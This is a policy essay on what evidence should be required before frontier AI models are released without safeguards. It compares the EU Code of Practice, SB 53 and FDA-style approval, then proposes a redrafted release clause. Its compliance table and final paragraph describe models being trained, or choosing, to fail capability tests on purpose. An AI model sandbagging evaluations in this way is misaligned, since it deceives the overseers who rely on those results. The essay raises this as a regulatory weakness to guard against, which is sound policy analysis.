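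For models that might act on their own initiative, they currently see no way to justify assuming full elicitation. Their rule would therefore halt development of any model whose safety case depended on that assumption, whatever its score. That may be the right policy if the danger is great enough, but it is a moratorium, and legislators should debate it as one instead of adopting it through a testing standard.

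The EU's Code of Practice already contains a weaker version of the idea. Its safety chapter requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. It does not require them to stop anything if the assumptions are poor.

### How much evidence the field can afford

SecureBio argues that people who dismiss evaluations altogether demand a quality of evidence that "the cost structure and release cadence of this field can't sustain". Waiting for better evidence also has downsides, which it thinks critics rarely consider. Benchmarks eventually become too easy, but usually only after a few generations of models. Researchers can then run the old and new benchmarks on the same models to keep a continuous record.

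The argument about cost is the weaker of the two. If a good laboratory trial cost $5 million, a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold would spend 1% of its annual revenue on it, and several developers could share the cost. The Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

Speed is a bigger problem, because a trial may cover last year's models by the time it is published. However, a finding that a model gives people real help stays useful longer than a finding that it doesn't. As a reader of SecureBio's post pointed out, a more capable successor presumably helps too, so the remaining question is whether the safeguards hold. A finding of no help can become useless with the next release. A rule could therefore require one shared trial a year and cheaper tests of every new model, and forbid developers from relying on an old finding of no help.

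### Waiting for evidence that nobody has to collect

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the broader predecessor to SB 53, he said California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that such demands can delay action on risks that nobody has been required to study. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation.

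Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, even when it can be a reason to postpone a ban, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 such rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports. Without these duties, companies have an incentive not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns businesses about engineers' emails, since an opposing lawyer could use a note about a design fault in court.

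In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues reserve the high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", and support registries and incident reporting in general terms. Their position is also reasonable, because a mistaken restriction can deprive people of a useful product. Casper and colleagues object that five of the article's seventeen authors had industry ties it didn't disclose. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

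One weakness of process rules is that they don't guarantee useful evidence. SB 53 is largely a process law, and a developer could apparently comply with it by running one multiple-choice exam. Requiring more documents could even make matters worse. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

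A process rule can also be as restrictive as a ban. A duty to complete a year-long trial before every release would count as process regulation, but it would keep each model off the market for a year. The burden a duty imposes is therefore a better guide to how much evidence it needs than its category.

### Why drug approval is a poor fit

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the techniques behind modern AI, wants an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration. AI companies have made similar proposals. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body to test models, which would eventually have to pass before release in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency that can block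 unsafe models.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test data to decide whether the company may proceed. A drug company tests more than it otherwise would because it needs permission to sell, and it follows the regulator's methods because it will need permission for its next product too. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this work for medicines, and frontier AI doesn't meet several of them.

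| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | A molecule doesn't change, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients | Fine-tuning or new software can change a model's risk after approval |
| The danger begins with use | A failed drug sits on a shelf | Thieves could take an unreleased model, and development itself carries risk |
| Testers can measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, occur often enough for statistics | Some possible harms have never happened, and nobody can give them a reliable probability |
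| The regulator can see the testing | Companies register drugs before human trials | Developers may withhold records, and the company deploying a model may not be the one that built it |
| The regulator can enforce the rules | Doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs out of ordinary use | A developer could move abroad, although large training runs are hard to hide |

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and risk measurement the greatest obstacles. The AI Office's powers to demand documents and run its own evaluations have since made testing somewhat more visible. But the Hugging Face breach supports their concern about development, because it happened during testing, too early for a veto over release to prevent it.

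They don't claim that the obstacles are permanent. The American drug law of 1906 allowed the government only to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. If AI regulation develops that slowly, a catastrophe could come before the regulator has learned enough.

Drug regulators also accept less than outcome-level evidence. In some fields, they approve most or all new drugs based on "surrogate endpoints", such as a smaller tumour instead of a longer life. The case for accepting benchmark scores is weaker, because researchers can follow patients to find out whether those with smaller tumours live longer, but they have no comparable way to check whether a lower score on a virology benchmark means fewer attacks.

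Even when follow-up is possible, it often doesn't happen. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI rule that let developers release a model first and supply the evidence later would probably have the same problem, unless permission ended automatically if the evidence didn't arrive.

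### Did the rules promise only disclosure and process?

One could object that this judges the rules by a standard they were never meant to meet. No legislature can guarantee that a technology will do no harm, but it can make companies follow a sensible procedure and publish what they find, so that other people can act on the information. CSET describes the Code's safety chapter in roughly these terms, as processes and measures that set a minimum standard for managing risk. On this view, it is unreasonable to complain that a developer hasn't proved its model harmless.

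This is a good defence of SB 53, which doesn't make release depend on an acceptable level of risk.

This defence is much weaker for the Code. In the European Commission's chapter, safety frameworks and safety mitigations both have the purpose of ensuring that systemic risks "are acceptable". Measure 4.2, taken alone, does describe a procedure, since the developer only has to determine that the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. But a recital requires readers to interpret every measure in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and criteria that any model could meet would do neither.

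OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is also a claim about results. If developers and regulators want to defend these commitments as procedures, they should limit the claim to whether the procedure was followed and what it found. An auditor can check the claim "We followed our framework and found no reason to withhold the model," but that claim doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable.

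### Two burdens of proof

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two burdens of proof as one. Legislators need some evidence to impose a duty, such as testing a model or adding safeguards, and a developer needs some evidence to be released from it. Uncertain evidence that is enough to impose a duty can be far too weak to justify lifting it.

Suppose that a testing programme costs $5 million and might prevent a loss of $10 billion. It is worth imposing if

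chance that it prevents the loss > $5 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.05%

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, that one dangerous model in ten would lead to the loss, and that testing would prevent half of those losses. The chance that testing prevents the loss is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.25%, which is five times the minimum. The duty to test is therefore justified even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

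The developer then asks to drop its safeguards. In the earlier example, where a missed danger was 100 times as bad as needless safeguards, dropping them was reasonable only if the chance of danger was below about 1%. The chance is still 5%, so the safeguards should stay until the developer provides better evidence. Casper and colleagues are right about imposing the duty, and Barnett and Thiergart are right that weak tests shouldn't release a developer from it.

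Bommasani and colleagues have a point about expensive duties. If the duty were a long delay that cost $1 billion, the required chance would be 10%, so a 0.25% chance would be far too low.

The US Commerce Department imposed a burdensome duty in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic shut both down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past the models' safeguards. It is unclear whether anyone independent had confirmed the finding, and Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

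The government hadn't published what evidence would satisfy it, either. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that without a standard, the government will refuse every request for a general release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests following older export controls, under which the government published technical thresholds but kept its assessment methods secret. Developers would then at least know when a review applied to them. A rule also needs to state what evidence would end the restriction or, if no such evidence exists yet, that the restriction is indefinite.

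### Rewriting a vague clause

The draft below replaces the condition in Measure 4.2 for one decision, releasing a model without additional biological safeguards. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Claim.** A developer may release a model without these safeguards only if the model is worse at troubleshooting the listed laboratory procedures than people who are just able to carry them out.
2. **Minimum evidence.** The developer must provide accuracy-level evidence from a rule-out test. Before testing the model, it must set a cut-off score and show that 59 people who have recently completed the procedures, and have no more than two years' laboratory experience, all score above it.
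3. **Linking argument.** The developer must explain why novices using such a model would be less than twice as likely to succeed in making a weapon as novices without it, and list every assumption. A reviewer chosen by the AI Office must find the assumptions justified.
4. **Safety margin.** The fully elicited model must score at least 10 points below the cut-off. Because there is no outcome-level evidence, the developer must also monitor for misuse and be able to restore the safeguards within 24 hours.
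5. **Expiry.** Permission ends after six months, or as soon as the model gains new tools or further training. The safeguards then return unless the developer has repeated the test and the review.

The number 59 comes from the required accuracy. If 5% of capable people would score below the cut-off, the chance that all 59 score above it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If all 59 do score above it, we can therefore be 95% confident that the test would wrongly rule out fewer than 5% of capable people. Measuring sensitivity to the same standard on models would require 59 models already known to be dangerous. Testing people avoids this but assumes that a model with the skill would also do well on the test, and the linking argument has to support that assumption.

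The six months match the Code's schedule for updating reports on a developer's most capable models. Under the Code, a new and better evaluation method can also be grounds for an update, but permission to sell the model doesn't lapse in the meantime.

| Addition | What it costs | How a developer could comply without better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Regulators must write a separate clause for each risk and keep the list of procedures current | Lobby for a short list, so that other dangerous procedures don't count |
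| Minimum evidence | Suitable people are hard to find; at $1,000 each for a day, fees alone are $59,000 | Recruit the most talented people the rule allows, whose high scores would justify a high cut-off |
| Linking argument | Expert reviewers are scarce, and some of the reasoning may be too dangerous to publish | Resubmit last year's argument, or bury a weak assumption in a very long document |
| Safety margin | Some harmless models keep their safeguards, and developers can't publish the weights of a model cleared this way | Train the model to do badly on the test |
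| Expiry | Developers must retest twice a year, and customers may face new restrictions at short notice | Repeat the old test with as little elicitation as the reviewer will accept |

The AI Office could prevent some of this by choosing the 59 people itself and keeping part of the test private, but it would need more staff. Training a model to fail is harder to deal with. An outside team with permission to fine-tune the model might recover the hidden ability, so the reviewer should be able to require such a test.

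The linking argument would still rest on judgement, because the draft doesn't require an experiment to confirm that a model less than doubles novices' success. Such an experiment could take about 620 people in each group, by the earlier estimate for the Massachusetts trial. The draft does require a number, which a later trial could prove wrong, whereas researchers have no comparable way to test "acceptable".

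This approach doesn't work for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. Such a model could cause harm in a way that no person would, or deliberately fail the test, so scoring below a cut-off based on human scores would be weak evidence that it is safe. For that risk, the second paragraph of the clause would have to state that no accepted test exists, and the safeguards would stay in place until someone developed one.
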